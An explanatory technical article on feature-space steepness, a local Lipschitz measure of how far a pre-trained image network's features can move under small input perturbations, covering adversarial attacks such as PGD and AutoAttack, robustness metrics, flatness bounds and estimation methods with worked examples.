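# Feature-space steepness as a measure of how vulnerable transferred representations are to small input perturbations

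## Pre-trained features and small adversarial perturbations

Feature-space steepness measures how far a neural network's internal description of an image can move when the image changes slightly. Researchers apply it to networks that one group trained on a large dataset and another reuses for its own task. The concern behind it dates from 2013, when image classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs were found to fail often on copies with changes a person can hardly see.

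### Reusing a trained network

An image classifier turns pixels into class scores. Its last layer is called the head, and the layers before it form the feature extractor, f. The feature extractor turns an image x into a list of numbers f(x), called the features. ResNet-18, a common small network, produces 512 of them. The head is usually linear, so it computes the scores as W·f(x), where W is a weight matrix with one row per class, and often adds a constant to each score. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

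Suppose an animal shelter wants software that identifies the breed of a cat or dog from a photograph. The shelter has a few thousand labelled pictures, too few to train a large network well from scratch, so its developer downloads a network already trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. The training on ImageNet is called pre-training, ImageNet is the source dataset, and the shelter's pictures are the target dataset. The developer replaces the old head, which has a row for each ImageNet class, with a new one that has a row for each breed.

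There are two usual ways to train the new head. Linear probing freezes the feature extractor and trains only W. (*ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021) calls this partial fine-tuning.) Full fine-tuning trains every weight in the network, starting from the downloaded values. Training from scratch, by contrast, starts from random weights and uses only the target dataset.

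The accuracy lost by using linear probing instead of full fine-tuning depends on the task. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods on twelve image datasets in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* On Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, their best ordinarily trained ImageNet networks reached 91.83% with a linear probe and 94.20% with full fine-tuning. On Cars, where the classes are car models, the figures were 44.63% and 91.52%. Full fine-tuning can be less accurate than linear probing when test images differ in kind from the training images. Across ten datasets that include such images, *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) reports that full fine-tuning was on average 2% more accurate on familiar kinds of image and 7% less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

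A linear probe uses the downloaded network's features unchanged, so it inherits any fragility in them. Full fine-tuning can change the features, which can make them more or less robust.

### Perturbations and their size

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" for images altered almost invisibly to make a network misclassify them. One of their first cases was a transferred model. They built a car detector on the last-layer features of a network with about a billion parameters, trained without labels on YouTube images and not fine-tuned for the new task. Faint changes to pictures of cars stopped the detector from recognising them.

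Small perturbations have to be chosen deliberately to fool a network. In the same paper, random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified. Perturbations about one-sixteenth as strong, computed for the particular network, reduced its accuracy to zero. A classifier's accuracy on noisy photographs is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy against an attacker who chooses the noise.

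An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an input x that makes the classifier mislabel x + δ, where the size of δ is at most a fixed limit ε, called the perturbation radius. A norm measures this size as a single number, even when δ changes thousands of pixels.

Take an image of three grey pixels with brightness 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Somebody changes them to 0.52, 0.18 and 0.81, so that δ = (0.02, −0.02, 0.01). The three norms in common use give three sizes:

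| Norm | Rule | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Add up the absolute changes | 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.05 |
| L2 (Euclidean) | Square the changes, add them, take the root | √0.0009 = 0.03 |
| L∞ | Take the largest absolute change | 0.02 |

An attacker with a radius of 0.02 may make this change only if the limit is in L∞, not in L2 or L1. On real images the norms differ much more. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers per image. Changing every number by 8/255, which is eight steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file, gives a distance of about 0.031 in L∞, 1.74 in L2 and 96 in L1. A radius therefore cannot be interpreted without its norm, and neither can any ratio built on such distances.

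Researchers mostly use a few conventional radii. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. These radii are meant to be small enough that no perturbation within them changes what the picture shows. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in L∞, nearly seven times the usual radius. Small-norm robustness is still a narrow notion, since a slight rotation of the camera can be a huge change in any of these norms, and Croce and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient.

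### Searching for the worst perturbation

The usual way to find an adversarial perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs access to the network's weights and a loss, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the correct label. The search begins at the original image or at a random point within the radius. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for each pixel the direction that raises the loss. In the L∞ version every pixel then takes a step of fixed size α in its direction. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, the attacker sets it back to the limit; this is the projection. The cycle repeats, often ten to a hundred times. In symbols, with Π for the projection,

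x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇ₓ loss) ).

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this search by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and therefore conjectured that other gradient-based methods would not do much better.

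PGD can nonetheless fail, which makes the network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures to the fixed step size, on which the result depends heavily, and to the standard cross-entropy loss. When a network gives its chosen class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic, and the search has no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by the same constant restores the gradient without changing any prediction, which shows that the apparent robustness came from the scale of the scores.

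Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and checks how they affect the scores, without using gradients. An image counts as withstanding AutoAttack only if all four attacks fail on it.

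Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench. Results based only on a short PGD run deserve more caution.

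### Accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the radius. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers report accuracy under a stated attack. That figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might find perturbations that the first one missed.

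Zhang and colleagues add a third measure, the decline ratio, which is the share of correct answers lost under attack. It equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, divided by clean accuracy. If one breed classifier drops from 90% to 45% under attack and another drops from 60% to 40%, the first has the higher robust accuracy, but its decline ratio is 50% against 33% for the second. The ratio helps when clean accuracies differ widely, as they often do between pre-trained and from-scratch models. However, a bad classifier can also have a low ratio. One that gives the same breed for every photograph has a decline ratio of zero, so the ratio only makes sense alongside clean accuracy.

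The main way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training. At each step, the trainer attacks the current network, typically with PGD, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as choosing the weights that minimise the largest loss an attacker can cause within the radius. Their CIFAR-10 network held up fairly well under AutoAttack, with Croce and Hein measuring 44.04% robust accuracy compared with a reported 47.04%. Later work has improved on this, and the ten CIFAR-10 models that *Auto-ART* (2026) takes from RobustBench range from 43.21% to 70.69% at 8/255.

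Adversarial training tends to lower clean accuracy. When Salman and colleagues trained one architecture on ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 77.37% with ordinary training and 66.12% with adversarial training at an L2 radius of 3. Many publicly available pre-trained networks have not been adversarially trained, and a developer who downloads one cannot tell from its clean accuracy how fragile it is.

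### Bounding how far the output can move

Attacks test a network one image at a time. Mathematics has an older way to describe how sensitive a function is, the Lipschitz constant. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where the double bars stand for a norm. The output can never change by more than L times the change in the input. If L is 10 and an attacker may move the input by at most 0.03, the output moves by at most 0.3. The norms on the two sides need not be the same, and a different choice gives a different L.

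A small Lipschitz constant guarantees some robustness to small perturbations. If a two-class classifier decides by the sign of a single score, the score function has Lipschitz constant L, and the score at some image is a distance s from zero, then no perturbation smaller than s/L can flip the decision, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains in its chapter on robustness. The textbook also notes the objection that a network with a tight limit on its Lipschitz constant may be too restricted to learn the task.

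A large constant proves much less, and Szegedy and colleagues note that large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist. They computed an upper bound for each convolutional and fully connected layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, and pointed out that these bounds multiply across layers. The eight values they list run from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. A real perturbation need not grow by that factor, because the product assumes that every layer stretches the change as much as it can, and the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the one that the next layer stretches most.

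Another reason this constant is a poor guide for the shelter is that it is global. It covers every possible input, including pixel arrays that look like static, but the developer cares about what happens close to photographs of cats and dogs. A local version of the constant measures the same ratio of output change to input change, but only for inputs within a radius ε of actual images.

The developer may have several pre-trained networks to choose from and want to know how fragile each will be as a breed classifier. One could train a head on every candidate and run AutoAttack on each result, but this would take time. A shortcut may be possible, at least for linear probes. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that networks that were more vulnerable on ImageNet tended to stay more vulnerable when reused with a new linear head. The question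 is whether a measurement on the feature extractor alone can predict how easily an attacker will fool the final model, before anyone trains or attacks it. Zhang and colleagues proposed measuring how well a pre-trained extractor fits the new task's images by its steepness, the most that its features can move per unit of input change near those images. They took low steepness as a sign of robustness.

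## What the steepness of a feature space is

Steepness belongs to a feature extractor and a set of images together. Zhang and colleagues call it local Lipschitzness, or LL, and compute it as

LL(f, X) = (1/n) · Σᵢ max ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)‖₁ / ‖xᵢ − xᵢ′‖∞,

where X holds the n images x₁ to xₙ, and the maximum runs over every altered image xᵢ′ within L∞ radius ε of xᵢ.

The formula compares each image with all altered copies in which no pixel value has moved by more than ε. For each copy, it divides the sum of the absolute changes in the features by the largest change in any pixel value. Steepness is the largest of these ratios for each image, averaged over all the images. The formula contains no labels and no head.

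### An example with two inputs and two features

Suppose an extractor takes two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and produces the features 3x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂. This is the linear map f(x) = Ax, where the matrix A has rows (3, 1) and (0, 2). If the pixels change by δ = (δ₁, δ₂), the features change by (3δ₁ + δ₂, 2δ₂), and the L1 size of that change is |3δ₁ + δ₂| + |2δ₂|.

For a given largest pixel change t, the L1 size peaks when both pixels move by the full t, which leaves only their directions to check:

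- Both pixels move the same way, δ = (t, t). The features change by (4t, 2t), and the ratio is 6t / t = 6.
- The pixels move in opposite ways, δ = (t, −t). The features change by (2t, −2t), and the ratio is 4t / t = 4.

The steepness of A is therefore 6. It is 6 at every radius because t cancels, and on every dataset because A is linear, so a given perturbation changes its output by the same amount for every image.

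Steepness is harder to compute for real extractors. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so even a linear map would have 2³⁰⁷² combinations of directions to check, and a nonlinear network may have its largest ratio at a point where some pixels have moved only part of the way. Researchers search for the maximum with a procedure similar to PGD, so the steepness values they publish are estimates.

### The choices in the formula

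The maximum reflects an attacker who picks the perturbation, whereas a mean over random perturbations would describe how features respond to noise.

Steepness is an average over the images in a dataset, so it can hide a wide spread in their ratios. If nine images have a ratio of 10 and a tenth has a ratio of 1,000, the steepness is 109. Ten images with a ratio of 109 each give the same steepness, although an attacker faces a very different task. We therefore cannot tell from steepness alone what share of the images is easy to attack.

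The L∞ norm in the denominator matches the common attack in which every pixel may change by up to ε, and the L1 norm in the numerator adds up the changes in all features. Other norms give different values. With the Euclidean norm in both the numerator and the denominator, the value for A is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The square of this factor is the larger eigenvalue of AᵀA, which has rows (9, 3) and (3, 5). The eigenvalues solve λ² − 14λ + 36 = 0, so the larger one is 7 + √13 ≈ 10.61, and the spectral norm is √10.61 ≈ 3.26.

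Steepness tends to grow with image size and the number of features, because all pixels can change at once and the L1 norm sums over all features. If the extractor in the example produced each feature twice, its steepness would double to 12, even though the copies add no information. Comparisons are safest between extractors with the same number of features, measured on images of the same size. Yang and colleagues, who applied the same formula to class scores, measured 425.71 for an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10 and 32,228.51 for one on a subset of ImageNet. The two cases differ in image size, radius and network, so these figures do not show that the second network is 76 times as fragile.

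The radius ε limits how far from each image the search can go. Increasing it adds candidates for xᵢ′ without removing any, so the true steepness cannot fall, and a steepness value is incomplete without its radius. Yang and colleagues used the same radius as in their attacks: 0.1 for MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for the ImageNet subset.

The choice of dataset matters because a network is not equally steep everywhere. For example, suppose an extractor takes one pixel of brightness x and computes one feature, 10 · max(0, x − 0.5). The feature stays at zero for dark pixels and rises with slope 10 for bright ones. At a radius of 0.03, an image with brightness 0.2 has a ratio of 0, and an image with brightness 0.8 has a ratio of 10. The extractor's steepness is therefore 0 on a dataset of dark images and 10 on a dataset of bright ones.

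Zhang and colleagues use this dependence on the data to ask whether features suit a new task. They built a dataset called Alphabet from the 26 English letters, shifted and covered with random noise, with 1,000 training images per letter. They then trained one network on ImageNet and another on Alphabet, and measured the steepness of both networks' features on the Alphabet images. The ImageNet features had a steepness of 367.4, about eleven times the 32.9 of the Alphabet features. They conclude that the ImageNet features do not fit the letters.

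The comparison uses the same images for both networks, so image size cannot explain the gap, but a difference in the overall scale of their features could explain part of it. Zhang and colleagues also give no value for the ImageNet network on ImageNet images, so we cannot tell whether its features are steep on letters in particular or on most images.

### Related measures of sensitivity

Steepness never exceeds the global Lipschitz constant in the same norms, and it can be much smaller. *CARTL* (2021), which proposes a method for robust transfer learning, uses the global constant and calls a function non-expansive if that constant is at most 1.

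Some authors define a local Lipschitz constant that is stricter than steepness. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020), both points of the pair may lie anywhere in a region, whereas the steepness formula fixes one of them at the original image. For the one-pixel extractor at brightness 0.48 and radius 0.03, the highest ratio under the steepness formula is 0.1 / 0.03 ≈ 3.3, reached at 0.51, where the feature is 0.1. If both points are free, 0.505 and 0.51 give a ratio of 10.

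As the radius ε shrinks towards zero, the steepness ratio at an image approaches a norm of the Jacobian at that image. The Jacobian is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which feature i changes with pixel j. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) defines the norm of such a matrix as the largest size of its output over all input vectors of size at most 1, where the input and output may be measured in different norms. For the steepness ratio, the input norm is L∞ and the output norm is L1.

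At brightness 0.48, the one-pixel extractor has a slope of 0, so its Jacobian norm is also 0. Its steepness ratio at radius 0.03 is 3.3, because that radius includes the bend at 0.5, which the Jacobian at 0.48 does not reflect. Many image networks also consist of linear pieces joined at bends, because their hidden units apply the ReLU function, max(0, ·). These networks have no well-defined slope exactly at a bend. *LipBaB* (2021), a method for computing Lipschitz constants exactly, relies on a result that lets it ignore those points, since nearby points with a well-defined Jacobian already attain the maximum Jacobian norm.

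For the linear map, the Jacobian is A at every input, but "the Jacobian norm" is still ambiguous. It is 6 from L∞ to L1 and 3.26 between Euclidean norms. A third option is the Frobenius norm, the Euclidean length of the matrix's entries listed as one vector, which here is √(3² + 1² + 0² + 2²) = √14 ≈ 3.74. It is easy to compute and never falls below the spectral norm, but it does not measure the largest stretch over all input directions.

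The adversarial sensitivity score, or AS score, measures feature movement without dividing by the input change. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, introduced it to bound the robustness of linear probes:

AS(f, X) = (1/n) · Σᵢ max ‖f(xᵢ + δ) − f(xᵢ)‖₂, with ‖δ‖ < ε.

The norm on δ can be any norm that suits the attack. For A and an L∞ radius of 0.1, the worst change again moves both pixels the same way. This changes the features by (0.4, 0.2), so the AS score is √(0.16 + 0.04) = √0.20 ≈ 0.45. Doubling the radius doubles the score to 0.89 and leaves the steepness at 6.

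The Euclidean norm of a vector is never larger than its L1 norm, so with an L∞ radius of ε the AS score is at most ε times the steepness. In the example this limit is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The actual score can be much lower. Suppose a feature rises with slope 10 until it has gained 0.05 and then stays level. At a radius of 0.03 the steepness ratio is 10, so the limit is 0.3, but the feature moves by only 0.05. The AS score measures how far an attacker can push the features, whereas steepness can be high because of a steep but very short stretch.

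The AS score also depends on the dataset. Nern and colleagues tested a network that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet. It scored 2.75 on Intel Image (scene photographs), 15.7 on CIFAR-10, and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing).

Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes, so a function can be steep without being curved. The line 6x has a slope of 6 and no curvature. The parabola 100x² has a slope of 0 at x = 0 but a second derivative of 200, and its steepness ratio there at a radius of 0.03 is 100 × 0.03² / 0.03 = 3. Yang and colleagues call a classifier "smooth" when its ratio of output change to input change is low, but texts on optimisation often use the word for low curvature.

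### From class scores to features

Steepness began as a measure of a whole classifier. Yang and colleagues take a function f that turns an image into one score per class. They call it L-locally Lipschitz at radius r around an image x if

|f(x)ᵢ − f(x′)ᵢ| ≤ L · dist(x, x′)

for every class i and every x′ within distance r of x. To measure real networks, they use what they call the empirical Lipschitz constant, whose formula is symbol for symbol the one that Zhang and colleagues later adopted. The definition limits each score separately, while the measurement adds up the changes in all scores. If the outputs of A were class scores, they could change by at most 4 and 2 per unit of input change. The definition would then hold with L = 4, but the empirical constant would be 6.

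Zhang and colleagues kept the formula but let f stand for the feature extractor. Croce and colleagues had already computed local Lipschitz constants layer by layer, at a radius of 8/255, for networks of one architecture trained on CIFAR-10. They found that the ordinarily trained network was the least smooth at every layer.

Measuring steepness at the features leaves out the head, which determines which feature changes affect the class scores. In the example extractor, the features have a steepness of 6 whichever head is attached, but the steepness of the class scores depends on the head. A head with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) computes its scores from the difference between the two features. If the pixels change by (t, −t), the features change by (2t, −2t) and the scores by (4t, −4t), so the class scores have a steepness of 8. A head with rows (0, 1) and (0, −1) ignores the first feature. Its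 scores can change by at most (2t, −2t), so their steepness is 4.

The worst direction can also differ between features and scores. The features of A move most when both pixels increase or decrease together, but the scores of the first head move most when one pixel increases and the other decreases. Zhang and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues to support a close relation between feature-space steepness and robustness. The measurements in that paper are of class scores, so they are only indirect evidence about features.

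### Sharpness and the weights

Steepness is different from sharpness, which in machine learning usually describes how fast the loss rises when the network's weights change. Training moves the weights towards a minimum of the loss. A small further change to the weights raises the loss a lot at a sharp minimum and only a little at a flat one. Measuring steepness involves varying the images while keeping the weights fixed, which is the reverse of measuring sharpness. Sharpness also requires a head and labels, because there is no loss without them.

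*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) uses one measure of sharpness that averages the loss over random weight changes, and another that relates the size of a weight change to a rise in loss above a set amount. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) includes both average-case and worst-case measures. Many researchers instead measure sharpness as a kind of curvature, using the trace of the Hessian, which sums the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight.

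Researchers first became interested in flat minima because they seemed to go with good accuracy on new data. Later studies found that adversarially robust networks often lie in flatter regions, and that training for flatness can make a network more robust even without adversarial examples. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) reviews these studies.

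A simple identity explains why weights and inputs might be related at all. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, start from a layer that multiplies features f(x) by weights W. For any square matrix B of the right size,

W(f(x) + B f(x)) = (W + WB) f(x).

A change to the features therefore has the same effect as a certain change to the weights. For instance, suppose the features are (2, 1) and the weights for a single score are (1, −1), so the score is 1. Lowering the first feature by 10% and raising the second by 10% changes the score to 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7. Keeping the original features and changing the weights to (0.9, −1.1) also gives 0.7.

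Petzka and colleagues used the identity to derive relative flatness,

κ = Σ ⟨wₛ, wₛ′⟩ · Tr(Hₛ,ₛ′),

where the sum runs over all pairs of rows of W, ⟨wₛ, wₛ′⟩ is the inner product of two rows, and Tr(Hₛ,ₛ′) is the trace of the part of the Hessian that belongs to them. Despite the name, a small κ means a flat minimum. The inner products solve a known problem with the Hessian. In a ReLU network, one can multiply the weights of one layer by 10 and divide those of another by 10 without changing any output, yet the plain trace changes. Relative flatness does not.

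They wanted to explain accuracy on new data, and compared 110 trained versions of a small network on CIFAR-10. Relative flatness correlated with the generalisation gap (the difference between expected loss on new data and loss on the training set) more strongly than four other measures did. The theory assumes that labels stay constant under small changes to the features. It averages over directions of change, while an attacker looks for the worst one. It also starts at the features, so it leaves out the step from pixels to features, which steepness measures.

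Walter and colleagues tried to add that step. For softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities p, and the usual cross-entropy loss, they use a simpler upper bound on relative flatness that they call relative sharpness. For one image it equals

κ = ‖W‖² · ‖f(x)‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

They then assume that the feature extractor has a Lipschitz constant L. At a minimum, they argue, an input change of Euclidean size at most δ raises the loss by no more than

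(δ²L² / 2r²) · κ + (δ³ / 24r³) · kmL⁶,

where r is the smallest length of a feature vector, k the number of classes and m the number of features. Doubling L multiplies the first term by four. Even in this theory, a flat minimum offers little protection if the extractor is steep.

They mainly conclude that flatness gives local but not global robustness. Part of the reason is the factor pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), which shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Summed over two classes, it is 0.5 when both have probability 0.5, but about 0.02 when one has probability 0.99. In one experiment, they followed a ten-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 images at an L∞ radius of 8/255. Relative sharpness rose at first, peaked near the boundary between classes, and then fell almost to zero as the network became confident in the wrong class. Low sharpness at an image therefore does not mean that the network's predicted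 label is right.

In another experiment, Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. Larger factors made the network flatter, and under a weak attack the loss hardly rose at first, then shot up. In their model, this multiplication changes neither the features nor the highest-scoring class for any input, so steepness and true robust accuracy stay the same while the measured sharpness changes. A low sharpness value may therefore reflect only a confident classifier. Walter and colleagues recommend assessing the feature extractor and the classifier separately.

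In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) disputes the bound itself. At a minimum of the average loss, the slopes for individual images cancel out, but each may still be far from zero. The bound leaves out these slopes and keeps only the curvature and a smaller remainder. Opazo's counterexample has three identical training inputs, x = 1, two with one label and one with the other. The best possible classifier gives the majority label a probability of 2/3. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss of a majority example by 0.00232, over 210 times the 0.000011 that the bound permits.

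The omission also matters in trained networks. In five CIFAR-10 networks, Opazo moved the features of 2,048 test images by 0.1% of their length in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The loss rose by more than the curvature term in every case, and the omitted slope term was typically about ten times as large. Opazo also shows that adding the same vector to every row of W leaves all predictions unchanged but can make relative sharpness arbitrarily large. Walter and colleagues said they did not intend their bound as a tight practical guarantee, but these objections concern whether it holds at all. Their observations about attacks and confidence do not depend on the bound.

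Opazo's corrected bound restores the slope term and replaces relative sharpness with the largest distance between two rows of W. It guarantees that the loss stays within a chosen tolerance for all feature changes up to some size ρ. Dividing ρ by a proven Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor turns this into a guarantee about images. An estimated steepness cannot replace the Lipschitz constant, because it is an average over images and the search used to estimate it may have missed the largest ratios.

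## How steepness is estimated

Searching for damaging perturbations gives a lower bound on a large network's true steepness, and a proof based on the network's weights gives an upper bound.

### Why the exact maximum is out of reach

Finding the exact maximum is hard even for linear extractors. Suppose a linear extractor maps three pixels to the features x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₁ − x₃. The ratio is highest when every pixel moves up or down by the same full amount t. A feature then changes by 2t if its two pixels move in opposite directions, and not at all if they move together. Finding the steepness therefore means dividing the pixels into an "up" group and a "down" group so that as many features as possible have one pixel in each. At most two of the three features can, which gives a total change of 4t and a steepness of 4.

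The same construction works for any set of points joined by links, with one pixel for each point and one feature for each link. The steepness is twice the largest number of links that can be cut by dividing the points into two groups. Finding that number is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Computing the L∞-to-L1 norm of a matrix is therefore NP-hard too.

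Each ReLU unit in a neural network is either on or off at a given input, and the network's function can bend where a unit switches. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) note in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Exact answers may still be feasible for very small networks, but a feature extractor such as ResNet-18 is far too large.

### Searching with gradients

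The usual estimator adapts PGD to a new goal. For each image x, it works as follows:

1. Compute the features f(x) and store them.
2. Add a random perturbation within the radius ε to get a starting point x′.
3. Compute the ratio of feature change to input change at x′, and the gradient of this ratio with respect to the pixels of x′.
4. Take one PGD step in the direction that raises the ratio, with the usual projection.
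5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 and record the highest ratio found.
6. Start again from other random points and keep the best result.

The estimate is the average of the recorded ratios over all images. The procedure compares features only with other features, so it needs no labels. The animal shelter's developer could run it on unlabelled photographs before training a head.

The search cannot start at x, because the ratio there is 0/0. Maximising the feature change instead of the ratio does not solve this. The gradient of the squared Euclidean change is 2Jᵀ(f(x′) − f(x)), where J is the Jacobian of f at x′. This gradient is zero at x, so it gives the search no direction to follow.

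Restarts matter even for the small linear map from earlier, with features 3x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂ and a steepness of 6. Suppose the radius is 0.03, the step is 0.006, and the search maximises the L1 feature change. If it starts at δ = (0.01, −0.02), the features change by (0.01, −0.04). Raising the first pixel and lowering the second increases the L1 change, so the search reaches (0.03, −0.03) within four steps, where the ratio is 4. It stays there because any small move within the radius lowers the feature change. A start at (0.01, 0.02) leads to (0.03, 0.03) and the correct ratio of 6.

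Maximising the ratio and maximising the change can also give different answers. In the earlier example, the feature rises with slope 10 until it has gained 0.05 and then stays level, so the change reaches its maximum at an input change of 0.005. A search for the largest change may stop at an input change of 0.03, where the ratio is only 1.67 although the highest ratio is 10, which matters for steepness but not for the AS score.

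On real images, searching for the largest ratio and searching for the largest change take almost the same steps if both use only the sign of the gradient. The ratio's denominator depends only on the pixel value that has moved furthest, so for every other value the gradient of the ratio has the same sign as the gradient of the change. A random start within the L∞ radius leaves at least one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image very close to the limit. Both searches therefore mostly test perturbations of nearly full size and can miss steepness that appears only at smaller sizes. Repeating the search at smaller radii and keeping the highest ratio reduces this risk.

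### Settings in published measurements

The three papers that matter most for steepness describe their searches in different detail.

| | Yang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Nern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Class scores | Features | Features |
| Quantity maximised | L1 change divided by L∞ input change | L1 change divided by L∞ input change | Mean squared feature change |
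| Radius (L∞) | 0.1, 0.031 or 0.005, depending on the dataset | Not stated | 8/255 or 1/255, depending on the network |
| Steps | 10 | Not stated | 20 |
| Step size | 0.2 × radius | Not stated | 0.7 × radius |

With Yang and colleagues' settings, the steps together can move a pixel value by at most twice the radius, just enough to cross from one limit to the other. Each step is 0.0062 on CIFAR-10. They report only one run of each experiment, so their results do not show how much steepness varies between training runs.

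Nern and colleagues chose the step size that gave the highest AS scores across their tasks. This rule is sensible when a search can only underestimate the true score, because the highest estimate is then the closest. The mean squared change they maximize peaks at the same perturbation as the Euclidean change in the AS score, so it is a suitable objective for the search.

Zhang and colleagues describe their method only as "PGD-like" and do not report the radius, number of steps or number of restarts used for their steepness values. Another group repeating the measurement could not be sure of using the same settings.

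### A search can only underestimate

The largest ratio a search finds within the radius is a lower bound on the true maximum for that image. The average of these ratios over images is likewise a lower bound on the average true maximum. A weak search therefore makes a network look smoother than it is, just as a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

The ratio between two such estimates can be higher or lower than the true ratio, because the search may have missed more in one network than in the other. This applies to the elevenfold gap in the Alphabet comparison by Zhang and colleagues. For the order to reverse, though, the true steepness of the letter-trained features would have to be more than eleven times the value found. That would be a very large error for a working search, but a search without useful gradients could miss by that much.

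Random noise is a poor substitute for gradients because it can greatly underestimate steepness. Suppose a feature adds up the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, each with a weight of +1 or −1. Moving every number by t in the worst direction changes the feature by 3,072t, but moving each by t in a random direction typically changes it by only √3,072 · t, or about 55t, because most of the changes cancel. The estimated ratio is then too low by a factor of about 55. The DEEL project's software for networks with a limited Lipschitz constant includes a simple estimator that adds random noise of size 0.0001 to the input. Its documentation warns that the result applies only near the given samples and may be inaccurate in high dimensions.

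Gradients also fail when a network masks them, so that they give no useful direction even though the output changes. For example, suppose a feature rounds a pixel's brightness to the nearest hundredth and multiplies the result by 10. Its graph is a staircase with zero slope except at the jumps, so a gradient search has no direction to follow. But raising the brightness from 0.5049 to 0.5051 raises the feature by 0.1, which is 500 times the change in brightness. This ratio grows without limit as the two brightness values approach the jump from opposite sides.

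When a step function in the network masks the gradient, the tester can keep it for computing the features but replace it with a linear function for computing the gradient. The search for a perturbation then moves in a useful direction and may cross a jump in the step function. This works only if the tester knows which part of the network masks the gradient.

### CLEVER and sampled gradients

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a statistical alternative called CLEVER in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a robustness score designed not to depend on any particular attack. CLEVER uses a local Lipschitz constant to estimate how large a perturbation must be before it can change a classifier's prediction.

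The method uses the gap g between the scores of the predicted class and another class. If the attacker's perturbation is limited in an Lp norm, the Lipschitz constant of g is the largest value of ‖∇g‖ in the Lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, sets out this relation and uses it to explain why gradients are enough to estimate steepness. For an L∞ attack, q is 1, so the norm is the sum of the absolute derivatives over all pixels.

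CLEVER computes this norm at many random points around the image, divided into groups, and keeps the largest value from each group. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, drawn from extreme value theory, to these maxima and takes the distribution's finite upper endpoint as its estimate of the true maximum. The estimate can therefore be higher than every sampled value.

Suppose the predicted class leads another by 2 points and the estimated maximum steepness is 50 points per unit of L∞ input change. The score for that pair of classes is 2/50 = 0.04, and the overall score is the lowest over all rival classes. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) explains that the score cannot exceed the radius of the sampled region, because the estimated maximum may not hold outside it.

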